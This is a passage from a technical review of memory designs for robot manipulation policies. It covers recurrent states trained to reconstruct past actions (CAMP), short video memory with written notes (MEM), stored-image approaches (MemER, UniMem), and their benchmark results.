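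VideoUnmask and ButtonUnmask differ mainly in when the containers cover the cubes. In VideoUnmask, this happens in the opening video, which the subgoal writer receives every time it writes. In ButtonUnmask, it happens while the robot presses a button, and the writer has only the current image and its own earlier subgoals. A subgoal such as "press the button" doesn't record where the green cube was. MemER can store an image from before the cubes were covered, and it succeeded in 72% of episodes.

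The variant with sampled frames also has images from that period, but it did little better than π0.5, possibly because it keeps only 16 tokens per frame. Each token covers 64 by 64 pixels, which may be too coarse to locate a small cube. The same frames were enough for PatternLock and RouteStick, where the robot needs to know the path of a moving arm.

StopCube requires counting and precise timing. Written subgoals don't help with the timing, and both methods that used a trained subgoal writer failed in every episode. Token dropping also did badly, with a success rate of 5.3% at best. Dai and colleagues suggest that dropping tokens discards the wider view a policy needs to judge how far the cube is from the target.

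### Knowing what to do and doing it

In the oracle test, the simulator gave the policy the correct subgoal at every moment, and the policy only had to carry it out. Average success was 49.6% with simple subgoals and 84.1% with grounded ones. Most of that difference comes from tasks with several similar objects. In VideoUnmask, the simple subgoal "pick up the container hiding the green cube" does not specify which container that is, and success was 33%. With the grounded subgoal, which adds the container's position, success was 99%.

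The best variant without an oracle reached 44.5%, so roughly 40 of the points it lost came from lacking the correct next step and 16 from failing to carry it out. The split is approximate because the oracle replaces object recognition and planning as well as memory. The oracle's score is also not a strict upper limit, because visual tokens beat correct subgoals on RouteStick, where past frames show the path.

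Some tasks are hard even when the robot has the right instruction. The success rate stayed at 15.6% on InsertPeg and 49.7% on StopCube. In cluttered scenes, the arm often handled the wrong object or knocked others over.

The human score, by contrast, measures memory without motor control. Eighteen people watched 800 episodes in short clips and chose each next action from a list, and a planner then moved the arm without error. They succeeded in 98% of InsertPeg episodes. On PatternLock they reached only 84%, below the 97% of the policy with correct subgoals, because they forgot parts of the path. Some people also lost count in SwingXTimes and StopCube.

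Later work supports the view that most of the loss came from the robot's memory of the task rather than its physical execution. *ReflexMem* kept the policy released by Dai and colleagues and changed only how the system records the state of the task. Success rose from 32.7% to 80.9%, close to the 84.1% ceiling reached with correct memory from the simulator. When separate routines also took over the physical work in five of the tasks, success rose to 92.9% and the ceiling to 96.0%.

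### Why the recurrent variants scored low

The six recurrent variants barely improved on π0.5. Dai and colleagues think the training was unstable, because they attached shallow recurrent layers to a model pretrained without any. They suggest that recurrence needs to reach deeper into the network and be pretrained.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The average scores of the recurrent variants had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.7 points over the nine runs, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for the variants with visual tokens. But the recurrent variants also had a harder time in other ways:

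- They used batches of 16 examples instead of 64 because of their memory needs on the graphics cards. With the same 80,000 training steps, they processed a quarter as many examples.
- They had to compress up to 64 frames of 64 tokens each, or 4,096 tokens, into 512.
- Their training error came only from the last step of each sequence, or the last eight, so it gave weak guidance on what to keep from the beginning.

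Any of these could have lowered the scores, and no experiment separates their effects. The test-time training design averaged between 22.0% and 22.4% across the three ways of connecting the memory, which suggests that the state contained too little useful information for the connection to matter. The state did contain some useful information, since the recurrent variants succeeded in 57% to 65% of PickXTimes episodes, compared with 43% for π0.5.

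The result therefore applies to two recurrent designs and one training recipe. *μVLA* (2026) added recurrent memory to OpenVLA-OFT and reached 96.2% on LIBERO, so recurrence need not damage a pretrained model, although LIBERO hardly tests memory. CAMP trains its recurrent state to predict the robot's past actions and works on tasks that do require memory.

### Another base model and a real robot

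Using one base model makes the comparison fair, but the ranking may hold only for that model. When Dai and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenVLA-OFT, language memory beat visual memory, reversing the original order. Simple subgoals scored 21.6% and grounded ones 19.5%, while visual tokens scored 9.1% and 9.6%, roughly the same as the model's average of about 9% without memory.

OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action network, so Dai and colleagues could use only the context connection, which was not the best for π0.5. They point out that π0.5 has had much more training in locating objects in images, which may be why including positions in the subgoals helped it but not OpenVLA-OFT.

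RoboMME also compared π0.5 with the best subgoal variant and the best visual variant on a real arm. The comparison used 350 demonstrations for four tasks that resemble simulated ones, with ten trials of each task.

| Task | π0.5 | Grounded subgoals | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a number of fruits in a bin | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Find the cube under a cup | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pick up the same blocks again | 1 | 5 | 6 |
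| Redraw a pattern | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total, of 40 | 4 | 19 | 25 |

Both memories clearly beat π0.5. The difference between 19 and 25 successes could be chance, and so could subgoals' lead on the fruit task. Only the pattern task gives some confidence that one memory is better than the other, and its result matches the one from PatternLock in simulation.

### HIDE and SEEK

Dai and colleagues conclude that no single memory design does best on every task. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in September with their benchmark HIDE, in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*. HIDE has 15 simulated tasks in three groups: counting repetitions, recalling an earlier state of the scene, and tracking which steps are complete. Each task has 100 demonstrations and 25 test episodes.

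Their method, SEEK, combines three memories:

- A window holds the latest few entries, each of which records what the scene looked like and where the policy intended to act.
- An anchor is the one older entry that looks most similar to the current view. SEEK chooses it again at each decision.
- A counter starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the policy predicts that a stage has ended.

When Shi and colleagues tested each of these alone, the counter was best for counting, the anchor for recall and the window for tracking steps. All three together did better than any one alone in every group and succeeded in 62.9% of episodes. History that is too short can be useless, as in the plate example. Success on the counting tasks was 46.4% with no stored entries, 44.2% with two and 61.6% with six.

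The benefit of memory depended on the task. SEEK pressed a button the right number of times in 92% of episodes, while SAM2Act, the memoryless policy it extends, did so in 16%. When the task was to stack a given number of blocks, SEEK scored 48% and SAM2Act 56%. The number of blocks already stacked is visible, so there was little to remember. With 25 episodes per task, an eight-point difference is not meaningful, but the gap on the button task is far too large to be chance.

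A model from RoboMME scored only 18.4% on HIDE, and 2.4% on its counting tasks. This is not a fair comparison of memories, because SAM2Act alone scored 42.7%, more than any of the VLAs. SAM2Act combines images from four depth cameras into a three-dimensional view and predicts the next important position of the gripper, and a motion planner moves the arm there. The fair measure of SEEK's memory is its gain over SAM2Act, about 20 points.

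The same kind of policy did badly on RoboMME. SAM2Act+, which is SAM2Act with a memory bank, scored 51.2% on HIDE but 21.4% on RoboMME, where it failed every episode of StopCube, InsertPeg, PatternLock and RouteStick. These tasks need precise timing or continuous movement, which a policy that moves from one key position to the next does not provide. A method's score therefore depends on how the robot moves as well as on what it remembers.

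On a real arm, SEEK averaged 89% over four tasks with 25 trials each, compared with 47% for SAM2Act+ and 13% for π0.5.

SimpleMemVLA, which combines past video with written subtasks, ranks first among 21 methods on all sixteen RoboMME tasks, Yin and colleagues report. It averages 88.3%, compared with 82.0% for *EvoMem-VLA* (2026), which also combines memory with subtask descriptions. The finding that no design is best on every task therefore holds for the fourteen variants of March 2026, each of which had one kind of memory, but not in general.

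High scores on tabletop tasks do not yet carry over to robots that move around. Volovikov and colleagues tested five VLAs with memory on tasks in which a mobile robot has to remember, for example, which drawer it used. The best succeeded in 10.7% of trials, compared with 1.8% for the memoryless control. On three of the tasks, no policy succeeded in any of 100 trials.

### Objects that look alike

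The positions in RoboMME's grounded subgoals matter most when the robot can't distinguish two objects by their appearance. Chung, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation*, built the LIBERO-Mem benchmark around this case, with ten simulated tasks that use identical-looking bowls and plates. In one, the robot swaps two bowls by way of an empty plate. Halfway through, the image shows two bowls on two of three plates, and the robot can tell which bowl is which only from the history. Other tasks require the robot to lift a bowl and put it back three, five or seven times.

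Chung and colleagues' own method keeps 16 vectors, called slots, and trains each one to track a single object across frames. A recurrent state for each slot summarises that object's recent movement. They measured the share of subgoals each policy completed. π0 and a version of the slot network with eight past frames but no recurrent state both reached 5.0%. The full method reached 14.8%, although the simulator supplied it with the correct subgoals. It failed completely at swapping bowls.

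This is far below the 84.1% that correct subgoals gave on RoboMME. Subgoals in LIBERO-Mem, such as "bowl 1 on plate 3", name an object without giving its position. The name helps only if the network has kept track of which bowl is bowl 1, and its slots apparently did not do so reliably. The network handled objects well enough in general, since it succeeded in 83.0% of episodes on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

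The first task has only one bowl and two subgoals: lifting the bowl and putting it back on the plate. Three of the four networks scored exactly 50%, which is what a robot would score if it lifted the bowl every time and never put it down.

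## CAMP: a recurrent state trained on the robot's past actions

The recurrent variants in RoboMME did little better than a policy without memory. A recurrent state still seems well suited to a robot because its size is fixed, so each update takes the same amount of compute after ten minutes as after ten seconds, and nobody has to choose which frames to store. But it is hard to train. Before the robot learns to act, CAMP (Compressed Action Memory Policy) trains a recurrent network to reconstruct what the arm has done so far in the episode.

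### How a recurrent state works

A recurrent network keeps a vector h and recomputes it at every step from its previous value and the newest input x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The policy then chooses actions from hₜ and the current observation. When a plate needs three wipes, the state can differ after the first and second wipes even if the camera images match, because each state depends on the one before it. The classic design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Its learned gates have values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each stored number to keep and how much new information to add. A gate that stays near 1 can preserve a number for hundreds of steps.

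Robot researchers used recurrent networks before VLAs existed. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared plain behaviour cloning with BC-RNN, which uses a recurrent network. In a simulated task where two arms clear a bin and hand over a hammer, BC-RNN succeeded in 71% of rollouts and the plain version in 17%. On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, BC-RNN did worse than the plain version when both received exact object positions (19% against 29%) but better when both received camera images (67% against 20%).

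Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that history helps a policy imitate people, whose actions may depend on more than the current view. But the result is weak evidence about aliasing. Zhang and colleagues later used tasks from the same collection as a control in which the current observation is enough. Their memory policy did about as well on those tasks as memoryless ones.

### What action prediction leaves out

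Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through the states that led to it. If a robot at step 400 needs something it saw at step 10, the error has to be traced back through 390 updates. This takes too much computation with large models, so researchers usually trace errors back only a few steps. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReMem-VLA* that the network then cannot learn from errors in its predicted actions what to retain over hundreds of steps.

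Even backpropagating errors through the whole episode would give the state little guidance about what to remember. A 24-second plate-wiping task at 20 steps per second has 480 steps, and the number of wipes so far affects the correct action only at the end of each wipe. At nearly all other steps, the current image is enough to predict the next few centimetres of movement. Training on these steps can fill the state with short-term detail, or with the last action, which the policy can then copy.

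### Reconstructing the arm's path

*Remember what you did?* (2026) introduces CAMP, which uses a two-layer LSTM with a state of 64 numbers. At each step, the network receives the previous image from a fixed camera, the arm's pose and the previous action. A simple output layer must reproduce the past actions from the state alone, over a window as long as the whole episode. Past-token prediction uses a similar target for policies that receive past frames.

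After two wipes, the arm's past path has two dips toward the plate, and after a third wipe it has three. A state that can reproduce the path must therefore differ between the two moments. Training the state to do this encourages the network to keep the count at every step, even when the count doesn't affect the next movement. The recordings already contain the past actions, so the training needs no manual labels.

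CAMP does not ask for every past action exactly. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a sequence of L numbers as a sum of cosine waves. Apart from scaling, the strength of wave k is

cₖ = Σₙ aₙ · cos(π(n + ½)k / L),

where aₙ is the action at step n, for instance the target height of the gripper. The coefficient c₀ gives the average height, c₁ measures a slow drift over the whole window, and higher values of k correspond to faster changes. CAMP keeps the first 32 coefficients for each part of the action that varies in the task, and errors in the faster waves count less. In a 600-step episode, half a cycle of the fastest wave lasts about 19 steps. The target thus preserves where the arm went and in what order, but loses most jitter and very brief taps.

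CAMP represents actions as absolute positions because these change slowly and a few slow waves describe them well. A second training term penalises the network if it reconstructs the same past action differently at two times. This helps stop its record of early events from drifting.

### Rounding the state

After pretraining, the LSTM supplies information to a diffusion policy, which also receives the current images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. CAMP rounds the LSTM's state to the nearest vector in a learned codebook of 128, and the policy receives only a code derived from that vector. The code gives the policy at most 7 bits of information about the past each time it predicts a chunk. The LSTM keeps updating the unrounded state, so rounding errors do not build up.

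Recording which of three goals the robot has reached takes 3 bits, so seven bits are enough for that but too few to identify one demonstration among several hundred. According to *Remember what you did?*, without rounding the policy relies on which particular path the robot took and generalises poorly.

The policy is then trained in two stages. In the first, the LSTM is frozen while the policy learns to use its output. In the second, both train together on the action error, with the LSTM's learning rate set to a tenth of the policy's.

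### Removing one choice at a time

*Remember what you did?* tests these choices on a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into three goal regions, in any order, without repeating any. The last row is a Diffusion Policy with the same action network but no memory.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full CAMP | 94% |
| No codebook | 60% |
| Raw past positions as the target | 66% |
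| Fourier coefficients as the target | 64% |
| Memory and policy trained together from the start | 66% |
| Pretrained memory, frozen throughout | 80% |
| Pretrained memory, adapted without a frozen stage | 46% |
| No memory | 56% |

Four of the reduced versions score between 60% and 66%. If each had 50 trials, as in the paper's other simulated comparisons, these scores are within sampling noise of the 56% scored without memory. So a recurrent state gave little benefit unless several design choices were right at once. The Fourier result is surprising because that transform also describes a path as a sum of waves. But it treats the sequence as repeating, so the jump from the end back to the start spreads over many coefficients.

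The frozen stage matters because an untrained policy makes large errors at first. If these errors update the LSTM immediately, they erase what it learned in pretraining before the policy can use it. Keeping the LSTM frozen throughout avoids this but scores 14 points lower, since the LSTM never adapts to the policy.

The memory's reconstruction error rose from 0.35 to 1.46 during the second stage, while success rose from 80% to 94%. Reconstruction seems useful mainly for getting long-term information into the state, and training on the action error can then remove the details that don't affect decisions.

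Results from a second method support this reading. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory called IMPRINT to π0.5 and pretrains the memory to reconstruct past images, actions and arm positions, and to estimate how much of the task is complete. On the nine RMBench tasks, success was 50.8% when the memory was trained only on the action error, 58.8% when it was pretrained and then frozen, and 72.7% when it was pretrained and then trained further. The largest version, with 1,024 vectors, reconstructed the past best but succeeded slightly less often than one with 256.

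Wu and colleagues adapt the memory without a frozen stage, and it does not collapse. In their design, the connection between memory and policy starts close to zero, so the memory barely affects π0.5 at first. This may protect the memory the way CAMP's warm-up does.

### The same policy with and without memory

Diffusion Policy uses the same action network as CAMP, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects CAMP's memory. The comparison is especially clean on the T-block tasks, where the physics of pushing stays the same and only the hidden information changes. Each score comes from 50 trials.

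| Task | What the current view hides | No memory | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Push-T | Nothing that matters | 94% | 98% |
| Three goals in any order | Which goals are done | 56% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks | Where each block started | 74% | 94% |
| Swap with shuffled starts | The same, varying between episodes | 48% | 92% |
| Find the low-friction track | Which tracks have failed | 62% | 90% |

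On ordinary Push-T, CAMP and the memoryless policy differ by two trials. The difference grows to between 20 and 44 points when the view hides something, which is the pattern memory should produce. On the three-goal task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 320 raised CAMP from 42% to 94%, while the memoryless policy fluctuated between 26% and 56% with no upward trend, as the plate calculation predicts.

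The gain was smaller on seven simulated 3D robot-arm tasks. In most of them, the robot has to try options and remember which ones failed.

| Task | What the robot has to remember | No memory | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-Swap | Where two blocks started | 18% | 86% |
| Uncover-Blocks | Which covers it has lifted | 66% | 90% |
| Stack-Lego | Which of two blocks would not stack | 54% | 72% |
| Probe-Insert | Which of three holes it has ruled out | 40% | 54% |
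| Find-Soda | Which drawers were empty | 48% | 62% |
| Button-Lightbulb | Which button lights which bulb | 6% | 36% |
| Open-Door | Which of three doors are locked | 54% | 50% |
| **Average** | | 40.9% | 64.3% |

Block-Swap accounts for two-fifths of the total gain. Excluding that task, the averages are 60.7% and 44.7%. The gains of seven trials each on Probe-Insert and Find-Soda could individually be due to chance, although six of the seven tasks improved.

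*Remember what you did?* explains why CAMP showed no gain on Open-Door by saying that a short task with only three doors does not clearly require memory. This can't be the whole explanation, because Probe-Insert and the track task also have three options each, and CAMP led on them by 14 and 28 points respectively.

π0.5 averaged 26.8% on the seven tasks and MemoryVLA 5.7%. MemoryVLA received one camera view and no wrist camera, which made it hard to grasp small objects. Its score is therefore not a fair measure of its memory bank, as the paper acknowledges.

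### Where "0% to 70%" comes from

The paper's headline rise in success from 0% to 70% comes from a single task, the three-goal T-block on a real arm, where the memoryless Diffusion Policy succeeded in none of ten attempts and CAMP in seven. In simulation, success on the same kind of task rose from 56% to 94%. On the real arm, the policies without memory pushed the block roughly towards one goal, then wavered between goals and never lined it up. A memory of past pushes may also help the robot stick to the goal it has started on.

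CAMP also succeeded in seven of ten attempts on two other real tasks, where every other policy scored zero. In one, the robot had to swap two cans. In the other, it had to wipe one of two identical plates with either of two brushes, put the brush back, and then wipe the other plate with the other brush. The view before the second wipe doesn't show which plate or brush the robot has already used. π0.5 reliably picked up the first brush but then kept wiping a single plate.

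In the fourth task, the robot had to find which of three holes accepts a peg. CAMP succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts and Diffusion Policy in 5, the number expected from one random guess per attempt. The memoryless policies succeeded only when their first guess was right.

The size of these gains is uncertain because seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The difference from zero is still too large to be chance. Each policy learned each task separately from 100 demonstrations, so the results do not show whether one recurrent memory can handle many tasks.

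### When the robot saw the cue but did not touch it

Past actions help only if they differ between the cases that the robot has to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues include one simulated task where they differ and one where they don't. In the first, the robot must touch each of three identical containers once, and its own movements record which ones it has touched. In the second, a marker comes down into one of five identical plates and leaves, and the robot must put a cube on that plate. The robot's own movements don't depend on the marker, so the path that CAMP's LSTM is pretrained to reconstruct is the same in all five cases. The LSTM also receives the images and could store the plate's location, but its pretraining doesn't reward that.

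In CAMP's Button-Lightbulb task, the robot presses buttons to find out which bulb each one controls. Its past actions show which buttons it pressed, but not which bulb came on, which is the information it needs. CAMP had its lowest score on this task, 36%, which fits this explanation, although the task may also be hard for other reasons. The robot's own movements can also be ambiguous. In the marshmallow task of Mark and colleagues, for example, the arm's retreat doesn't show whether the grasp succeeded.

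Li and colleagues tested a remedy on a real robot arm by training the network to also reconstruct an earlier camera image. In one task, the robot had to put back the fruit that was on a plate at the start. Success rose from 34% to 82% with this extra target, and predicting the first image of the episode worked best. The extra target made little difference on three tasks that required timing, counting scoops or pressing buttons in order.

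IMPRINT's ablations are consistent with this. Reconstructing only actions and arm positions gave 62.7%, reconstructing only images gave 66.9%, and reconstructing all targets together gave 72.7%. On RMBench's Cover Blocks task, Wu and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the order of the hidden colours from the adapted memory with 91.5% accuracy.

Some tasks require the robot to remember both its past actions and its past observations. In the casting task in *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), the robot has to infer an object's properties from what it did and saw over several throws. Other recurrent methods train the state to predict what the robot will observe next, which leads to world models.

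### Recurrent policies trained on actions alone

Some recurrent policies work without a reconstruction target, which weakens the case for one. *μVLA* adds 64 memory vectors to OpenVLA-OFT, passes them from one step to the next, and trains them on the action error alone. On five simulated memory tasks from the MIKASA-Robo benchmark, average success rose from 42% to 84%. Feeding the training data in time order, without any memory, accounts for 6 percentage points of that gain.

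Most of the remaining gain came from two tasks in which the robot sees a coloured object, the object disappears, and the robot has to pick the matching one. A memoryless version of OpenVLA-OFT that always received the first frame of the episode averaged 85%. On this set of tasks, the recurrent state helped about as much as one stored image.

The best version traced errors back over only two steps. Tracing over one or eight steps gave 57%. On the task with five colours, the two-step version succeeded 93% of the time, although the table was empty for five steps between the cue and the choice. So a short training window doesn't strictly limit how long the state can hold a fact, because the vectors still pass from one step to the next without interruption.

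However, the two-step version lost about three-quarters of its recall when empty phases lasted 20 steps, compared with one to five steps in training. Success stayed at 0% to 2% on tasks in which the robot has to track how far it has turned an object.

μVLA also blocks the memory vectors from reading the actions that the model is predicting, to prevent copying. CAMP makes its state encode actions on purpose, but over a whole episode and in compressed form, so that copying the last command is not enough. In the one setting where μVLA ran with and without the block, average success was 57% both times.

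Li and colleagues don't learn the update. Their memory is a running average with fixed weights, which changes at two speeds, once per frame and once every 30 frames. With this memory, the policy averaged 94.5% on four simulated tasks, compared with 17.8% without recurrence. When they made the update learnable, the policy lost almost all its memory on the one task they tested. In μVLA, by contrast, a running average did worse than the learned two-step update. The two models differ in many ways, including whether the pretrained backbone stays frozen, so neither result settles which update is better.

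*ReCAT* (Vanjani, Hatab and colleagues, 2026) removes the truncation. Its recurrent layers process each demonstration from start to end in one pass, so training errors can propagate back to the beginning, and it uses no reconstruction target. On a real arm, the policy added exactly two scoops of soil to a pot and then planted a flower in 85% of 20 attempts, and it waited about 30 seconds before adding a pepper to a pot in 95%. Policies with a short history scored 10% or less on both tasks. CAMP's tests include nothing like the waiting task, in which neither the arm nor the scene moves during the wait.

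ReCAT's memory also contains one attention layer that keeps a vector for every past step. When Vanjani and colleagues removed this layer, along with the attention layer in the network that encodes each observation, success on the soil task fell from 85% to 25%. ReCAT's performance may therefore not be due to the fixed-size state alone.

On the soil task, state updates that add new information to old reached success rates of 85% and 90%, while one that overwrites similar entries reached 20%. The overwriting version made exactly two scoops in 14 of 20 attempts but finished only 4, so most of its failures came after it had counted correctly.

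Changing the width of the recurrent state had an even larger effect. Widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 gave success rates of 15%, 20%, 85% and 0% on the same task, with one training run for each. With variation this large, it is risky to judge recurrence from a single configuration, whether the scores are low, as in RoboMME, or high, as here.

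## MEM: short video memory and written notes for longer tasks

A recurrent state has to hold everything the robot may need later in one vector, although some facts matter for seconds and others for many minutes. A robot cleaning a kitchen may have to remember for ten minutes whether it has soaped the dishes. If a bowl slips from its gripper, it needs the angle and height of the failed grasp, but only until the next try. MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory), which Physical Intelligence released in March 2026, stores the recent past as compressed video and earlier events as short written notes. The company added it to π0.6, a successor to π0.5, and tested it on household jobs that require memory for up to fifteen minutes.

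### How the two memories work

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, split the policy in two. A high-level policy takes the current observation oₜ, the task instruction g and the existing notes mₜ. It writes the next subtask lₜ₊₁, such as "wash the bowl", and a new version of the notes:

π_HL(lₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁ | oₜ, mₜ, g).

A low-level policy then generates an action chunk Aₜ from that subtask and a window of recent observations:

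π_LL(Aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, lₜ₊₁, g).

The low-level policy runs at a high frequency and the high-level policy at a lower one. The notes affect the arm only through the subtask.

The window takes a lot of computation because most of a VLA's computation goes into images. π0.6's image encoder cuts each image into patches and compares every patch with every other. In every fourth layer of the encoder, MEM also compares each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier frames. Comparing all n patches of all K frames with one another would take about n²K² operations, while comparing patches within each frame and then across frames takes about Kn² + nK². With 1,000 patches and 18 frames, that is about 18 million operations instead of 324 million.

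The upper layers of the encoder then drop the vectors of the past frames. Only the current frame's vectors, which by then include information from the earlier frames, go on to the large model behind the encoder. The large model therefore receives about as many tokens as it would without memory, which keeps the delay short enough for dexterous control. The robot also keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk.

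MEM's encoder adds no new weights to train because it reuses the existing ones to compare frames across time. It marks each frame's age with a fixed code, which is zero for the current frame. Given a single image, the encoder initially computes exactly what the original encoder did, so training can start from an ordinary pretrained model.

Torne and colleagues pretrained the whole system on robot demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, human corrections, and image and video tasks such as captioning. Each pretraining sequence contained six frames, one second apart. When they trained it further on particular tasks, they extended the window to as many as 18 frames and 54 seconds.

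Demonstrations contain no notes, so Torne and colleagues generated them with a language model. For each recording, they gave the model the subtask labels so far and whether each subtask had succeeded, and asked it to summarise what would still matter later. They also asked it to shorten where it could, so that a list of three bowls with their colours becomes "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". The high-level policy learned to predict these summaries.

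### A bowl that slips

Suppose the robot is putting dishes away and its notes read "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter."

1. The high-level policy chooses the subtask "pick up bowl".
2. The gripper closes and comes up empty. The miss is now in the video memory, and the low-level policy can try a different grasp.
3. The high-level policy runs again. The bowl is still on the counter, so it repeats the subtask and leaves the notes as they were.
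4. When the gripper holds the bowl, the high-level policy adds to the notes that it has picked up a bowl, and moves on to the next subtask.

A simpler system would list every subtask it had issued. After two misses, that list would contain "pick up bowl" three times, which almost never happens in the demonstrations because people usually succeed on the first try. The same mismatch between demonstrations and deployment harms policies that use many past frames. Torne and colleagues tested such a list, and it worked much worse than the summaries. In a 2026 talk, Torne (*Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*) added that the plain list is less physically accurate. It records what the robot set out to do, whereas the summary changes only after something has happened.

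### Fifteen minutes in a kitchen

Two of the long tasks took place in kitchens. In the first, the robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe from cabinets, drawers and the fridge, and had to close whatever it had opened. Torne and colleagues trained it on 42 recipes and tested it on five of them, in kitchens and with objects it had not seen. In the second, it wiped the counters, put food away and washed dishes with soap and running water. In this task, the current view may not show whether a dish already has soap on it or whether the robot has washed both sides. Each policy made ten attempts per recipe or task and earned one point for each step it completed, out of roughly six to eight.

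π0.6 without memory struggled with both tasks, and neither memory was enough by itself. Without the video, the robot sometimes kept washing a plate or wiping a surface indefinitely, since it could not tell how long it had been doing so. Without the notes, it lost track of the steps it had finished and of the doors it had opened.

The third task, making a grilled cheese sandwich, tests timing. The robot gets the point for cooking if each side spends between 30 seconds and 3 minutes in the pan. A 54-second window is long enough to show that 30 seconds have passed, so the robot doesn't need notes for this. The fifteen-minute figure is therefore how long the notes have to last. The notes are a few sentences long at any moment, and the detailed video memory never reaches back more than about a minute.

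### Comparison with other short memories

Torne and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier kinds of memory on π0.6 and compared them with MEM's video memory, without the notes. They again ran ten rollouts of each policy on each task. The tasks included finding an object a person had put in one of four drawers, adding exactly two scoops of coffee beans, and emptying a grocery bag when the main camera can't see inside it.

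| Memory | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Often close to guessing: 25% for the drawer, 50% for whether to add another scoop |
| Pooled | The average of all past frames, as one token | Helped with counting scoops, but struggled with where several mugs had been and how many groceries were left |
| Joint positions | The arm's past poses | Helped when the robot had to remember its own movements, but not with which drawer held the object |
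| MEM video, without pretraining | Recent frames | Better than pooling |
| MEM video, with pretraining | Recent frames | The only one to do well on every kind of task |

The arm's poses fail on the drawer task for the reason that limits CAMP's pretraining, since it was a person who hid the object.

MEM also matched π0.6 on dexterous tasks that need no memory, such as folding shirts and building a cardboard box, so adding past frames did not hurt performance as it usually does. Torne and colleagues credit their pretraining data, which mixes good and poor attempts at different speeds, making it harder for the policy to learn to copy its last action. Results from the version without pretraining support this only in part. They show that pretraining with memory helps a policy use memory, but not whether the benefit comes from the variety of the data or the amount.

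### Learning from a failure a few seconds ago

In a further test, the robot had to change its approach after a mistake. One task was to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in the training data. The other was to open a fridge with no visible sign of which side the hinge was on. For both tasks, Torne and colleagues recorded failures followed by a person's correction. They trained MEM with the failure still in its video memory, and trained π0.6 without memory on the same corrections.

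MEM did better on both. *[Paper Notes] MEM* (2026), a summary of the work, reports gains of about 11% for the chopstick and 62% for the fridge. With ten rollouts per policy, the chopstick gain is roughly one more success and could easily be chance, but the fridge result is much stronger.

A rollout counted as a success if the robot opened the door within four grasps. According to Physical Intelligence, the memoryless model kept repeating the same approach. It behaved like a deterministic policy that retries from an unchanged view. Even random guessing would have helped, since a policy that picked a side at random each time would choose correctly at least once in 94% of rollouts (1 − 1/2⁴).

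MEM's notes usually leave out failed attempts, so the robot can use a failure only while it remains in the video window. If it returns to the same fridge five minutes later, it may start on the wrong side again. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) instead let the notes record failures. On a real arm, their high-level model could write that the gripper had not secured the object, then command the arm to reopen the gripper and try again. They show this in logs but don't count how often it worked. They also say that doing it reliably will require demonstrations with many kinds of failure, which MEM's summaries avoid depending on.

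### MemER: stored images and short commands

MemER, the earlier design, has the same two levels but stores selected frames instead of notes. Its high-level model starts from a model pretrained to understand video and needs only about 50 demonstrations with subtask labels to learn which frames to keep. If the robot has to return an object to its place, MemER can keep a frame showing that place, whereas MEM would have to describe it in words. But the low-level policy never receives that frame, so the high-level model has to convey the location in a short command.

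UniMem, a method from Osterberg and colleagues, gives text notes and stored images directly to the network that generates the actions. When a small classifier inside that network predicts that an event such as "grabbed spoon" has occurred, the system adds those words to the instruction and saves the current images.

On a real robot arm, with 15 trials per task, UniMem and MemER both succeeded in 87% of trials at measuring a hammer with a tape measure, a task for which a list of steps is enough. When the robot had to wipe the spot where a bottle had stood on a 60 by 80 cm table, UniMem succeeded in 80% of trials and MemER in 13%. Osterberg and colleagues had added words such as "left" and "centre" to MemER's commands, but these are too coarse to specify a spot on a table. When the robot had to pour beans into whichever of eight cups a person had tapped, UniMem succeeded in 60% of trials and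 MemER in 7%. Choosing a cup at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

UniMem was also about six times faster than MemER, at roughly 90 milliseconds per calculation, because it has no second large model and doesn't re-encode its stored images. MEM's low-level policy does see recent frames, but it depends on the subtask's wording for anything older than its window, as MemER's does.

### Text against images

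Osterberg and colleagues then removed the text or the images from UniMem. The table gives success rates in percent, from 25 trials per task in simulation and 15 on the real arm. The figures for three lifts are the average share of subtasks completed, and those for returning the box measure placement accuracy.

| Task | Neither | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a box and put it down three times (simulated) | 22 | 93 | 23 | 96 |
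| Tap the bin that holds the box (simulated) | 60 | 88 | 100 | 96 |
| Return a box to its exact place (simulated) | 6 | 30 | 52 | 79 |
| Tap the plate the box came from (simulated) | 8 | 20 | 96 | 96 |
| Measure a hammer (real) | 13 | 53 | 53 | 87 |
| Add three scoops of beans (real) | 0 | 27 | 20 | 93 |
| Wipe where the bottle stood (real) | 0 | 0 | 47 | 80 |
| Pour into the cup a person tapped (real) | 7 | 7 | 27 | 60 |

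Text did well at counting in simulation, where images did badly because the policy kept at most three past frames. Images did well at remembering places. But text's low scores were partly due to which words the system could write. In the cup task, the only note about the person's action was "human tap", which didn't identify the cup, so a policy with only text had to guess. A note such as "the person tapped the third cup" would have been enough. The bottle task is a better example of the limits of text, because no short phrase identifies a point on a table to within a few centimetres.

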